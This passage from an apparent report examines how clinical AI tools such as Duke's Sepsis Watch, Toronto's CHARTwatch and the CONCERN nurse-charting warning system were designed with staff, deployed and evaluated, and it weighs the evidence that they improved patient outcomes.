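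The interviews also revealed several hazards. Clinicians drew opposite conclusions from the same forecast. One thought a pump would be futile, while another thought the patient still had a chance. One forecast was that the patient would live for 21 days if the operation took place now. But the team rarely operated on the day of the meeting, and some clinicians wondered whether the patient could wait 21 days for the operation.

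Clinicians also wanted to know which factors contributed to a forecast so that they could treat them. But a factor that helps predict an outcome does not necessarily cause it. In Yang and colleagues' example, seeing people carry umbrellas helps predict rain, but taking the umbrellas away will not stop the rain. A doctor who mistakes a predictor for a cause might delay an operation to correct something that makes no difference to survival. The mock-up exposed these misunderstandings without putting a patient at risk.

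However, it could not show whether the chart would make a team reconsider a decision. The presentations ended in long silences because clinicians felt unable to judge a patient they had never met. They asked about the model instead, and when they learned that no trial had validated it, some felt that the researchers were wasting their time. The team calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because clinicians cannot judge the design without a validated model, but validating the model on current patients requires a design already known to be effective. A silent trial could validate the predictions, but staff would still have to use the tool, as they did with the sepsis alert at Duke University's hospital, before anyone could judge the design.

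Staff can also like a tool that has no effect on their decisions. *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (2021) describes seven heart-rhythm specialists who tried a working tool on five past cases. The tool predicted dangerous rhythms in patients with implanted defibrillators. The specialists found it reassuring and thought it could save time, but it did not change what they would have done.

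### Where feeding tubes get held up

A nasogastric tube carries food or medicine through the nose into the stomach. If it ends up in a lung instead, feeding a patient through it can be fatal. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) cite research in which up to 3 percent of tubes were in the airways, and a model that distinguished tubes in the lung from others with an AUROC of 0.98. They asked where such a model would be useful in a hospital.

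The researchers studied intensive care at University College London Hospitals. The lead researcher, who worked for Microsoft, followed a junior doctor through four shifts, including one at night, and examined selected patient records. She also interviewed six doctors and four nurses from intensive care, two stroke doctors, and three reporting radiographers, who interpret X-rays but are not medical doctors. She asked about five possible uses of AI, including an alert about a misplaced tube and an automatic report.

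A nurse first inserts the feeding tube and tries to draw up stomach fluid. If the fluid is acidic enough (a pH of 5.5 or less), the tube is in the right place. Hospital policy makes this the first test, but staff said it works in only 8 to 10 percent of intensive-care cases, partly because many patients take drugs that reduce stomach acid. A doctor therefore usually orders an X-ray and pages a radiographer, who brings a mobile machine to the bed. The image appears on the machine at once, but other staff can't open it on the hospital's system until the radiographer physically connects the machine to upload it. A doctor must then check the image and confirm in writing that feeding is safe.

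Staff complained more about waiting than about reading the images. At night, one radiographer might have to cover both X-rays and CT scans, and feeding-tube checks came last. Pages went unanswered. A doctor might leave a check to the day team rather than keep a radiographer past the end of a shift, and an experienced nurse might save up less urgent requests to avoid interrupting the doctors. Reading images faster would do little to reduce these delays. Although their project began with X-rays, Thieme and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at communication and scheduling.

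Misreadings were rarer, but they could be more dangerous. Staff estimated that about two tubes in six weeks ended up in a lung, and that colleagues caught almost all of them before feeding started. They blamed the remaining errors on tiredness, inexperience, looking at the wrong image, and poor image quality. One doctor remembered a senior colleague who saw the tip of a tube in what looked like the stomach and did not follow the rest of its path, which went through a lung.

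### Who should receive the warning

The researchers had assumed that radiologists would be the main users. But in intensive care, the official radiology report often arrived more than a week after the X-ray, although the hospital aimed for 12 hours. By then, ward doctors had usually made the decision themselves. The researchers compared the other people who might receive an alert.

| Possible recipient | Why an alert might help | What stands in the way |
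|---|---|---|
| Radiographer taking the image | Sees it first, and does this work on every ward | Usually may not issue the report; the software would have to run on the X-ray machine |
| Intensive-care doctor | Has the training and authority to approve feeding | Already checks as soon as possible, and may be busy with an emergency |
| Intensive-care nurse | Inserts the tube and starts the feeding | Has no access to the image system and no authority to approve the tube |
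| Reporting radiographer | Has expertise in reading X-rays | Often sees the image after the ward has acted, and works mainly during the day |

For now, the intensive-care doctor looks like the best person to alert. On the stroke wards, junior doctors are not allowed to approve a tube from an X-ray. They need a senior doctor or the official report, so moving suspicious images to the top of the radiology list could help them more than an alert. The same image model's results would therefore need to go to different people within one hospital.

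The person who should receive the tool's result could also change. A radiographer described a plan to teach everyone in England who takes chest X-rays how to decide whether feeding is safe. Nurses could learn to read the images too, but they might miss another disease that a doctor would notice. Discussing these options before anyone builds the tool takes little effort. If the developers first put it into the radiologists' software, moving it to the X-ray machine would require access to another manufacturer's system.

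Staff remain responsible for their decisions even when they receive an alert. One doctor said that he would always look at the X-ray himself because his licence was at stake, so an automatic report would save him little time. Another thought that a machine with full responsibility could save her 50 minutes a day, but a radiographer said that fully automatic reporting was illegal in Britain. Staff also worried that less confident colleagues might not dare to overrule a wrong answer, which can lead to automation bias.

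### Building on the checks already in place

The hospital already had several safeguards. Staff had to follow a written policy and pass a skills test. Junior doctors often asked a colleague for a second opinion. To approve a tube without a radiology report, a doctor filled in a template with six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tube passed below the diaphragm. Nurses checked the tube's position every shift and tried to test stomach fluid every four hours.

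Thieme and colleagues want AI to fit into these checks instead of giving staff a separate machine to supervise. For example, a model could complete the template's questions about where the tube runs, and the doctor would then decide whether feeding is safe. Or it could provide a second check after the doctor has filled in the template. Several clinicians preferred this option because they would still have to examine the image themselves.

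This approach seems sensible, but it would carry over the existing checks' weaknesses. In an audit by one of the junior doctors, only 83 percent of templates had all six answers. If software filled them in automatically, that figure could reach 100 percent while fewer doctors looked at the X-ray. One doctor raised this danger and suggested that the software work only after someone had opened the image. Some staff also complained that the existing checks delayed feeding, so another check could make the main problem worse.

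The template also assumes ordinary anatomy. In a patient with a hiatus hernia, part of the stomach lies above the diaphragm, and a tube that fails the usual check may be in the right place. Earlier surgery can also change where the tube should go, and in rare cases the organs are reversed left to right. A developer who learns this early can add medical history to the model's data or decide which patients the tool should leave to a doctor. But excluding too many patients would make the tool less useful. In one public collection, 33 percent of feeding-tube images did not show the whole area needed for the check.

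### What observation and interviews can miss

Both studies found gaps between official procedures and actual work. The heart-pump teams had a formal meeting, but doctors also made decisions in hallways. The feeding-tube policy started with an acid test that usually failed, and the official X-ray report came too late to guide feeding. A developer who relied only on policies and job descriptions would have designed a tool that did not fit how staff actually worked.

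Observation is less useful for rare events. If two feeding tubes enter a lung every six weeks, a researcher who spends 47 hours on the wards has about a one in ten chance of being there when it happens. Interviews can fill some of this gap, but staff forget incidents and may never hear about those on other shifts. They are also unlikely to describe a failure that has not happened yet, so some developers add a formal hazard analysis.

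The people interviewed may not have been typical either. The heart-pump researchers found participants through hospitals that agreed to work with them, and the London team recruited through a junior doctor and other contacts at a well-funded teaching hospital. The London team interviewed no radiologists, so its finding that radiologists were the wrong users comes from their colleagues, although the late reports support it. Neither team measured patient outcomes or compared its design with one made without consulting staff. They identified real problems that developers could avoid, but did not show how much harm avoiding them would prevent.

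Neither study interviewed patients. *Perceived Potential and Challenges of Supporting Coronary Artery Disease Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a broader consultation about a possible AI tool for heart disease, which included patients, caregivers, three kinds of heart specialist, administrators and industry representatives. Only 12 people took part, fewer than two per group on average. A single patient can raise a problem that the doctors overlooked, but researchers can't tell from one patient how many others share it.

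## Sepsis Watch at Duke: fitting an alert to nurses and doctors

The heart-pump researchers never got to try their forecast on a real decision, but a team at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina put its tool into daily use after consulting staff early and testing it silently. The tool, Sepsis Watch, is an app that shows nurses which emergency department patients have sepsis or are likely to develop it soon. Researchers watched and interviewed the people who used it, so we know a good deal about what happens between a warning and a treatment, but much less about whether patients did better.

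### Starting from missed treatment

Duke's clinicians proposed the project in October 2015. The hospital had already tried an alert for deteriorating patients, but it did not improve outcomes. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the alert popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients and that staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications.

The clinicians thought late detection was only part of the problem. American hospitals have to report how often they complete the SEP-1 bundle, which includes a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics within three hours, and more steps within six. At Duke, staff often completed some of these steps but not the later ones, so the team designed most of the software to track treatment after a doctor had confirmed sepsis.

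The team started in the emergency department because of the hospital's data. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that 68 percent of sepsis began within 24 hours of arrival there. Among patients who died after sepsis, more than 70 percent of cases first appeared in that department.

Statisticians, data scientists, IT leaders, nurses and several kinds of doctor designed the model and the workflow together. Clinicians chose the data and reviewed patient records to help set the threshold. Two nurses commented on successive versions of the screen. After the emergency department was chosen, two of its doctors and its nursing director joined the team. Patients had no direct say. Sendak and colleagues argue that the ethics review and the normal relationship between patients and staff protected patients'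 interests, but neither lets patients point out problems that staff have missed.

### What the model adds

The model uses 86 variables from the health record, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. Not all measurements are taken hourly, so one part of the model estimates each one's value at every hour and calculates how uncertain that estimate is. A neural network then processes the hourly values in order and calculates the risk that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours.

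Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues trained and tested the Sepsis Watch model on 42,979 past admissions (*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, 2020). Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for the National Early Warning Score, which Duke's nurses had used before. At three alarms an hour, the model caught 10.5 of the 17.9 sepsis cases on an average day, the older score caught 3.0, and a random forest, a simpler kind of machine learning, caught 10.1. The first version that Duke put into use also left out the part of the model that estimates missing measurements, with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement over the older score therefore did not require the most sophisticated model.

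Doctors' own actions also affect the score. Duke's definition of sepsis requires an order for a blood culture, and the model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests. One emergency physician complained of always getting a call from Sepsis Watch an hour after ordering blood cultures. Epic's first model had the same problem in Michigan. The problem matters somewhat less at Duke, because a call that adds nothing to the diagnosis can still remind the doctor of an unfinished treatment.

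### Three months without alerts

Before the launch, Duke ran Sepsis Watch as a silent trial for three months. In a silent trial, the software has to find data as they arrive, whereas a test on old records uses data that someone has already collected and cleaned. The Duke team used this period to correct differences in data formats and test every step from the health record to the nurse's screen.

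The team also set the alert threshold, partly according to how much work one nurse could do, and agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then examined 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, when it was probably clearer which patients had had sepsis. At the chosen threshold, a risk score of 60 percent, the positive predictive value was 20 percent, so four out of five high-risk alerts were false.

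As the death in Nairobi showed, a silent trial can hide a warning that a patient needs. At Duke, the four clinicians who had early access had helped design the system, and the team told its clinical reviewers to contact the treating staff if a patient needed immediate action. This makes the trial slightly less silent, but protecting a patient matters more. The instruction only works if somebody is watching the screen, because a review three days later comes too late to help.

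The trial could not test the telephone calls. In the first weeks after launch, some emergency physicians did not know what the programme was. The rapid-response nurses at first asked the charge nurse, who managed patient intake, to pass on reminders about treatment. This did not work well, so they started calling the patient's bedside nurse directly. A few rehearsed calls might have revealed both problems before launch.

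### From a red card to antibiotics

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. The first user was a nurse who had helped design it, and the department's medical director had told the doctors to expect calls.

Suppose a man comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever. The software collects new data from his record every five minutes and updates his risk of sepsis every hour. If his risk passes 60 percent, his name appears on a red card on a tablet elsewhere in the hospital. If he already meets the criteria for sepsis, the card is black. A rapid-response nurse reads his history, test results and the notes from the emergency department. She telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for him.

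The doctor decides whether the patient has sepsis. If she rules it out, the nurse moves his card to a list of screened patients. If she is unsure, the nurse keeps watching him. If she confirms it, the nurse moves him to a treatment list that shows which steps of the sepsis treatment bundle staff have ordered and completed. The nurse calls his bedside nurse if he has not received antibiotics the doctor ordered, and writes a note for the doctor who will take over his care on the ward.

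On an average day during the silent trial, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk. Roughly two-thirds of the cards that required a call therefore came from fixed criteria rather than the neural network's prediction, so even a perfect model would have left most of the nurses' work unchanged.

### Nurses calling doctors

Rapid-response nurses were a sensible choice because they already dealt with patients who were getting worse. They were also a small group that the team could train in person. Doctors said they tended to ignore computer alerts, but a call from a person got their attention at once.

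However, the calls reversed the usual flow of authority, since a nurse who had never seen the patient was asking a senior doctor about a possible missed diagnosis. The two groups had hardly worked together before. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020), one nurse said that urging a doctor she did not know to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Another said that some doctors asked whether the programme had to do with lawsuits. They feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

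Duke left the formal hierarchy in place. Nurses could not diagnose sepsis or order its treatment, and several said they did not argue when a doctor disagreed. This protects patients from unnecessary treatment when the model is wrong, but nurses may question a mistaken doctor only once. Sandhu does not report a way for nurses to get a second opinion in such cases.

The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and presented Sepsis Watch as a tool to support staff. Avoiding an alarming term may make staff more willing to accept a tool without helping them question it. The team gave nurses and doctors figures on the model's accuracy, but both groups told Sandhu that they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid.

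### The work nobody had planned

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the research institute Data & Society, studied the project as it developed. The research included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Other organisations funded her work, but she co-wrote one of the papers on Sepsis Watch with its developers.

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins later described the nurses' contribution as "repair work" in their report *Repairing Innovation*. A new tool disrupts the way people share information and defer to one another, and someone has to repair this before the tool can work. Data & Society says rapid-response nurses did most of this work at Duke, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued. The nurses used what they knew about schedules and asked doctors how they were, partly to gauge their mood.

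The original plan did not even include the nurse's review of the patient's record. Nurses started doing it because they expected doctors to ask questions. Two nurses had worked on the design, but the need became clear only when their colleagues had to make the calls.

Sandhu interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. The methods that made calls more acceptable could also delay them. Sandhu reports the delay caused by waiting for results, but the other risks in the table are inferences.

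| What nurses did | How it helped | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record first and mentioned a detail from it | Showed the doctor that the nurse knew the case | Takes longer when several cards appear at once |
| Discussed several patients in one call | Fewer interruptions | The first patient waits for the others |
| Avoided calling just before a shift change | The doctor was less likely to be rushing to finish | The warning waits for the next doctor |
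| Waited for more test results | Gave the nurse more confidence in the warning | Some of the early warning is lost |

One nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a doctor who was resuscitating another patient. The model predicts sepsis within four hours, so that delay could take up a quarter to half of the time available.

The hardest task was explaining the scores. Duke's clinical leaders had put accuracy ahead of explanations, reasoning that sepsis has many causes but largely the same treatment. This was reasonable for treatment, but nurses had to answer when doctors asked why a patient was at high risk. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Nurses could point to a fast pulse or an abnormal blood test, but they did not know whether these had raised the score.

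Nurses thought the tool was accurate and easy to use, and many enjoyed the investigative work. Doctors, however, had seen it miss patients who went to intensive care and flag others who had lung disease rather than sepsis. They also found the calls disruptive. Several thought the tool would be more useful to less experienced doctors or smaller hospitals. Some watched patients more closely or ordered tests sooner even when they doubted a warning.

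These interviews probably make the programme look somewhat better than it was. Department leaders invited the participants, and four of the 15 had helped develop the tool. Several members of the research team were named inventors of the model, which Duke had licensed to a company. The doctors' complaints are therefore more persuasive than the nurses' praise, although the nurses had more experience with the app.

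### Why the nurses' work is part of safety

Human oversight at Duke depends on a conversation between a nurse, who sees the score in the app, and a doctor, who sees the patient. Until they speak, neither can compare the warning with the patient's condition. If the nurse calls at a bad moment, the doctor may not answer, or may hang up before she has explained why she is calling, which can make a correct warning useless.

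This makes the arrangement vulnerable when staff change. A new nurse can learn the app in an hour, but learning the department's busy times and how much detail a particular doctor wants takes longer. Nurses also told Sandhu that a colleague who knew little about sepsis might rely too much on the model. A hospital can write down some of this knowledge, such as which facts to have ready before a call, but it can't write down the trust that a nurse and a doctor build over a year of dealing with each other.

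Work that does not appear in any report is also easy to cut. Duke's governance committee received eight regular figures, four on the number and movement of patients in the app and four on treatment. None measured unanswered calls or the time nurses spent on calls and records. The closest was the median time that patients stayed on the first list. If a manager gave the nurses more patients on the wards, the software would keep running and the treatment figures might not decline until weeks later.

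Duke recognised part of the problem and created a full-time position to connect the departments involved. In response to user feedback, it stopped requiring nurses to call a doctor who had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, and it added more space for comments in the app. These changes came after the launch, so being able to keep correcting the workflow mattered at least as much as the early consultation.

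Alerting nurses is not enough without this support. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced a chest sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful. This is only one account, but in it nurses had to interpret the device's warnings without enough information.

### Did patients benefit?

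Duke's public claims mostly concern how often staff completed the treatment bundle. In Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, programme manager William Ratliff gives preliminary figures from a conference talk. Average completion was 28 percent from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018 and 63 percent over the following two quarters. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the tool, also says that completion of the three-hour steps doubled.

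This is a large change, but its size depends on the starting point. Sendak and colleagues report that from March to August 2018, staff completed the three main steps due within three hours for 51 percent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department. The two starting figures probably count different steps or patients. The comparison has no control group. The hospital was also training nurses in sepsis care and discussing missed cases with doctors, which could have improved treatment even with a much simpler model.

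Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking introduction or completion of the bundle to sepsis mortality. Some steps may still help certain patients, but a hospital that doubles its completion rate cannot infer that fewer people died. Some patients may also have received antibiotics they did not need.

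Claims about saved lives rest on weaker evidence. The Duke institute's figure of eight lives a month describes the tool's potential before launch, not a result. According to Bedoya and colleagues' data, 337 patients with sepsis died in the hospital from March to August 2018, or about 56 a month, so saving eight would prevent one death in seven. A PS News article (2023) claims that Sepsis Watch "dramatically reduced" deaths from sepsis, but it cites only anecdotes from Duke's managers and clinicians.

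Duke registered a study of Sepsis Watch with bundle completion as the main outcome. Other outcomes included deaths, intensive care use and length of stay. Duke also planned to check for overtreatment, appointed an outside safety board, and discussed switching the tool off if care did not improve. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. Duke does not appear to have published the patient outcomes.

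Even those results would come from comparing two periods. The team considered randomising patients but feared that the few trained nurses would change how they treated patients in both groups. It suggested randomising whole sites in a later trial. Evidence from controlled studies has to come from other tools, such as the early-warning systems in Toronto, Boston and New York.

### The same model in another health system

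The model itself has performed well outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Wong and colleagues found a wider range for Epic's model, but they studied four separate health systems rather than departments within one.

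Valan and colleagues also report that the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. So although the model ranked patients very well, most of its warnings would be false at many thresholds, and somebody would have to check them.

The validation shows that the model can find similar patterns in another hospital's data, but not whether Summa has a nurse with time to read the records or doctors who will answer her calls. A small hospital's only emergency physician may be less able to take a call, however accurate the warning is. But nurses and doctors at a small hospital may already know each other, which would remove one of the main difficulties at Duke. Less experienced doctors might also benefit more from the warnings, as Duke's physicians suspected.

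Duke extended the programme to two community hospitals in June 2019. To find out whether the workflow transfers, hospitals like these could measure how long it takes to get from a red card to a conversation, how often nurses fail to reach anyone, and how soon treatment follows. Neither an AUROC nor a silent trial can provide these figures, so the hospitals would need a small live pilot with enough staff to intervene if calls go unanswered.

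### What it cost

Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. This excludes time from the many students and clinical fellows who took part. The team took more than two years to launch a pilot planned to last 12 months. In the last four weeks before launch, they spent nearly 12 hours a week just building relationships between the groups that would have to work together.

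It is unclear how much of the total went into involving staff rather than building the model and connecting it to the health record. Duke could reuse the technical infrastructure for other projects, and its leaders selected five more machine-learning proposals for launch in April 2019. Another hospital could save many of these hours by adopting the finished model, but it would still have to train its own nurses and introduce them to its doctors.

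The daily work also continues after the launch. On an average day, 21 patients triggered a card. If each took a nurse 15 minutes (a figure chosen only for illustration), the work would take more than five hours a day, before any follow-up on treatment. Duke's nurses did this alongside their other duties. A budget that covers only the software omits the nursing time needed to turn its warnings into treatment.

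## Early-warning systems in Toronto, Boston and New York

Duke has not shown whether Sepsis Watch saved lives, but researchers have compared deaths with and without two other early-warning systems. CHARTwatch comes from St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, and CONCERN comes from a team based in Boston and New York. Both estimate which patients on a ward are about to become dangerously ill, whatever the cause. Fewer patients died with either system, though the evidence for CONCERN is much stronger. Ward staff helped to develop both, but it is harder to establish how much their involvement contributed to these results.

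### How staff shaped CHARTwatch

The general internal medicine ward at St Michael's has 78 beds and admits about 4,000 patients a year, roughly 7 percent of whom die or move to intensive care. The developers considered predicting sepsis, kidney injury or readmission, and asked clinicians, managers and three patient and family advisers what would help most. In Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), project leader Amol Verma recalls that a warning that a patient might die or need intensive care was among everyone's top priorities.

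Clinicians then made choices that data alone could not settle. They wanted predictions for the next 48 hours, because a shorter period would leave too little time to act and a longer one would leave them unsure what to do. They also asked for no more than two false alerts for each true one. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) report in *From compute to care* that the system came close to meeting this limit. After launch, 27 percent of patients with alerts died or moved to intensive care, a higher-care unit or palliative care, so there were nearly three false alerts for each true one.

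An alert goes to the phones of the patient's medical team and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Twice a day, the charge nurse also gets an email listing every patient's risk group, and uses it to assign the sickest patients to experienced nurses and to avoid giving one nurse several of them. The palliative-care team gets a daily list of new high-risk patients and asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help.

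A committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff met every week at first to refine this response. To limit repeat alerts, the developers made the system wait 48 hours before sending another alert about the same patient, and since March 2022 it has sent no more than five per patient. The ward has about 84 patients and receives an average of 2.6 alerts a day.

Consultation could not reveal every problem. During the silent trial, the developers discovered that their software read "Na", the symbol for sodium, as a missing value, which a nurse could not have predicted. They also had to rescale results for troponin, a sign of heart damage, after the hospital switched to a more sensitive test.

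Staff did not always follow the agreed response either. The protocol calls for vital signs every four hours after an alert, or six sets in 24 hours, but Pou-Prom and colleagues counted staff as complying if they took at least four. Even by this lenient measure, compliance was 65 percent in the first months and 74 percent in early 2022.

### Did CHARTwatch reduce deaths?

In an evaluation published in 2024, Verma and his colleagues compared patients admitted between November 2016 and June 2020 with those admitted between November 2020 and June 2022, excluding palliative patients and anyone with COVID-19 or influenza. They also followed patients in the heart, kidney and lung units, which did not use CHARTwatch. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies, classifies this as a difference-in-differences comparison.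 This method tests whether deaths fell more where staff had the tool than where they did not.

The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical research, reports that non-palliative deaths on the general ward fell from 2.1 to 1.6 percent (adjusted relative risk 0.74, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). In the comparison units, deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.9 percent (relative risk 0.89, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.28).

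The 26 percent reduction, which Unity Health Toronto calls significant, is a borderline result because the confidence interval reaches 1.00, the value for no effect. If CHARTwatch caused the whole difference, it prevented about 20 deaths among 4,023 patients. The SGEM calculates that the result would not be statistically significant if seven patients had had different outcomes. The hospital had aimed for a 10 percent reduction. An estimate of 26 percent from a study of this size may well be too high, because a much smaller effect would not have been statistically significant.

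The comparison units provide weaker evidence than they seem to, because a significant fall in one place and a non-significant fall in another do not establish that the two falls differ. Dividing the CHARTwatch ward's 0.74 by the comparison units' 0.89 gives 0.83, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.3 for that ratio, so the ward with CHARTwatch may or may not have improved more than the others.

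The two groups of patients on the general ward may also have differed from the start. Unity Health Toronto's figures imply that 17 percent of the earlier patients reached the high-risk level, compared with 12 percent of the later ones. The high-risk alert cannot explain this difference, because it is triggered only after a patient reaches that level. The later patients may have been less ill, the new troponin test may have changed the scores, or staff may have treated medium-risk patients sooner. The researchers weighted the groups to make them similar in recorded characteristics, but unrecorded differences could remain. The pandemic also changed who came to hospital and how the ward worked.

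The daily email could also have reduced the count of non-palliative deaths without helping patients live longer, by leading doctors to move dying patients to palliative care. Those moves may still have been good care.

CHARTwatch seems to have changed what staff did. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* summarises a later study by Colacci and colleagues, in which staff recorded vital signs more often and gave more antibiotics after the launch. Among homeless patients, the share with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7 to 27.5 percent. The summary treats this rise as better care for a neglected group, but that depends on how well the orders reflected the patients' wishes, which the percentages don't show.

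Four of the researchers invented CHARTwatch and may receive shares in Signal1, the company that acquired it. The SGEM's guest reviewer is the hospital network's head of AI commercialisation. The hospital considered a randomised trial, which would have been more convincing, but detecting a 10 percent reduction in deaths would have taken more than 30,000 patients, over seven years of admissions to this ward.

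### CONCERN: nurses' worry as data

Nurses may sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change. They often write these worries in the record, but according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, other staff rarely read these notes. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a number in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way.

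CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) uses nurses' record-keeping to warn that a patient may be at risk. Suppose a nurse who would normally check a patient at midnight and four o'clock also comes back at one and two, and adds a comment. If the readings are all normal, a score based on them stays low. CONCERN's model instead uses the frequency and timing of the checks, and every hour it updates a risk score that doctors and nurses can both see.

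Several of CONCERN's developers work at nursing schools, including Sarah Rossetti at Columbia University and Kenrick Cato at the University of Pennsylvania. They describe the tool's design as user-centred, meaning that developers shape a tool around its users' needs. Most nurses on the wards, however, contribute only by keeping records. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. That is true, but keeping the records a model uses does not give nurses a say in its purpose or in what happens after a warning.

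### A trial on 74 hospital units

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns hospital units to get a tool or go without it. This avoids the problem Duke's team had feared, that the same staff would treat both groups.

The CONCERN trial covered 74 units in four hospitals belonging to two health systems, and its results were published in April 2025. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95 percent on the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, by Lee, Cato and colleagues, gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.644 (95 percent confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), which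 means that the risk of dying at any point during a stay was about 36 percent lower with the tool. Hospital stays were also 11.2 percent shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*.

The CONCERN trial provides much better evidence than Toronto's. Both groups were in hospital during the same period, so a pandemic or a new staffing policy would have affected both, and the confidence interval is well away from 1. But patients on the same unit share staff and routines, so 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units provide less information than the same number of individually randomised patients would. A reduction of a third is also remarkably large for software that only displays information. A second trial, run by people who did not develop CONCERN, would make that result easier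 to believe.

Accurate warnings do not always improve outcomes. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) describes a system that identified patients with almost nine times the usual risk of death. Researchers notified a nurse about some of these patients but not others, and found no difference between the two groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, therefore treats detection, communication and response as one process.

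Hospitals also need the capacity to respond to warnings. Peter Liu, who reviewed the CONCERN trial for the newsletter JournalFeed, was enthusiastic but advised hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

### How record-keeping habits could break the signal

CONCERN worked in two health systems, one in Boston and one in New York, but members of the team that developed it work in both cities. In other hospitals, the same patterns in nurses' charting may mean something different. The examples below are inferences from how the model works.

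| Habit at a new hospital | What the record shows | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses check every patient hourly because policy requires it | Frequent checks on sick and healthy patients alike | A worried nurse's extra checks no longer stand out |
| Nurses write on paper and enter everything at the end of the shift | No entries for hours, then many | The warning comes too late |
| Monitors send readings to the record automatically | Checks at whatever interval the machine uses | The model treats a device setting as a sign of worry |
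| Nurses have too many patients | Few extra checks, even on patients who worry them | The sickest patients on the busiest wards look safe |

The last error is the most dangerous because it is most likely when staff most need help. It would also be easy to miss in a hospital-wide average, so a silent trial should examine nights, weekends and understaffed wards separately.

The meaning of the score can also change after launch. A high score may lead nurses to check a patient more often, which may raise the score again. A nurse who knows how the model works might enter extra readings to get a doctor's attention. This could be a good way to call for help, but the score would no longer mean what it did in the trial.

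Other models that use staff behaviour have the same weakness. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (Steitz, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted deterioration at Vanderbilt University's hospital from the content and frequency of staff's pager messages. If a hospital replaces pagers with a chat app, staff may write more often and about smaller matters. A simple technical fault can also remove such data. CHARTwatch originally used nurses' notes, but its developers dropped them because the database connection was unreliable. CHARTwatch performed as well without the notes, whereas CONCERN would lose its main source of information.

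### What participation itself contributed

Neither evaluation can isolate the effect of staff participation. The Toronto hospital introduced a model, a response protocol, new training and closer cooperation with palliative care as a package, all shaped by the same consultation. The CONCERN trial randomly assigned which units received the tool, which allows a fair test of the tool itself, but it did not compare the tool with a version designed without nurses.

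Involving staff in a tool's design could help in two ways. They may improve the design, for example by asking for a 48-hour prediction, and another hospital could copy that improvement as easily as Seattle's emergency route for drugs. Staff may also trust the tool more and use it better because they had a say in it, a benefit other hospitals cannot get by copying the tool.

Experience with the two systems hints that design matters more. About 100 resident doctors pass through the Toronto ward each year, and most cannot have helped develop CHARTwatch. The same must be true of most nurses on CONCERN's 74 units. If these tools saved lives, they did so largely through staff who had learned to use them but had not helped design them. However, colleagues they trusted may have taken part in the design, so this does not rule out the second explanation.

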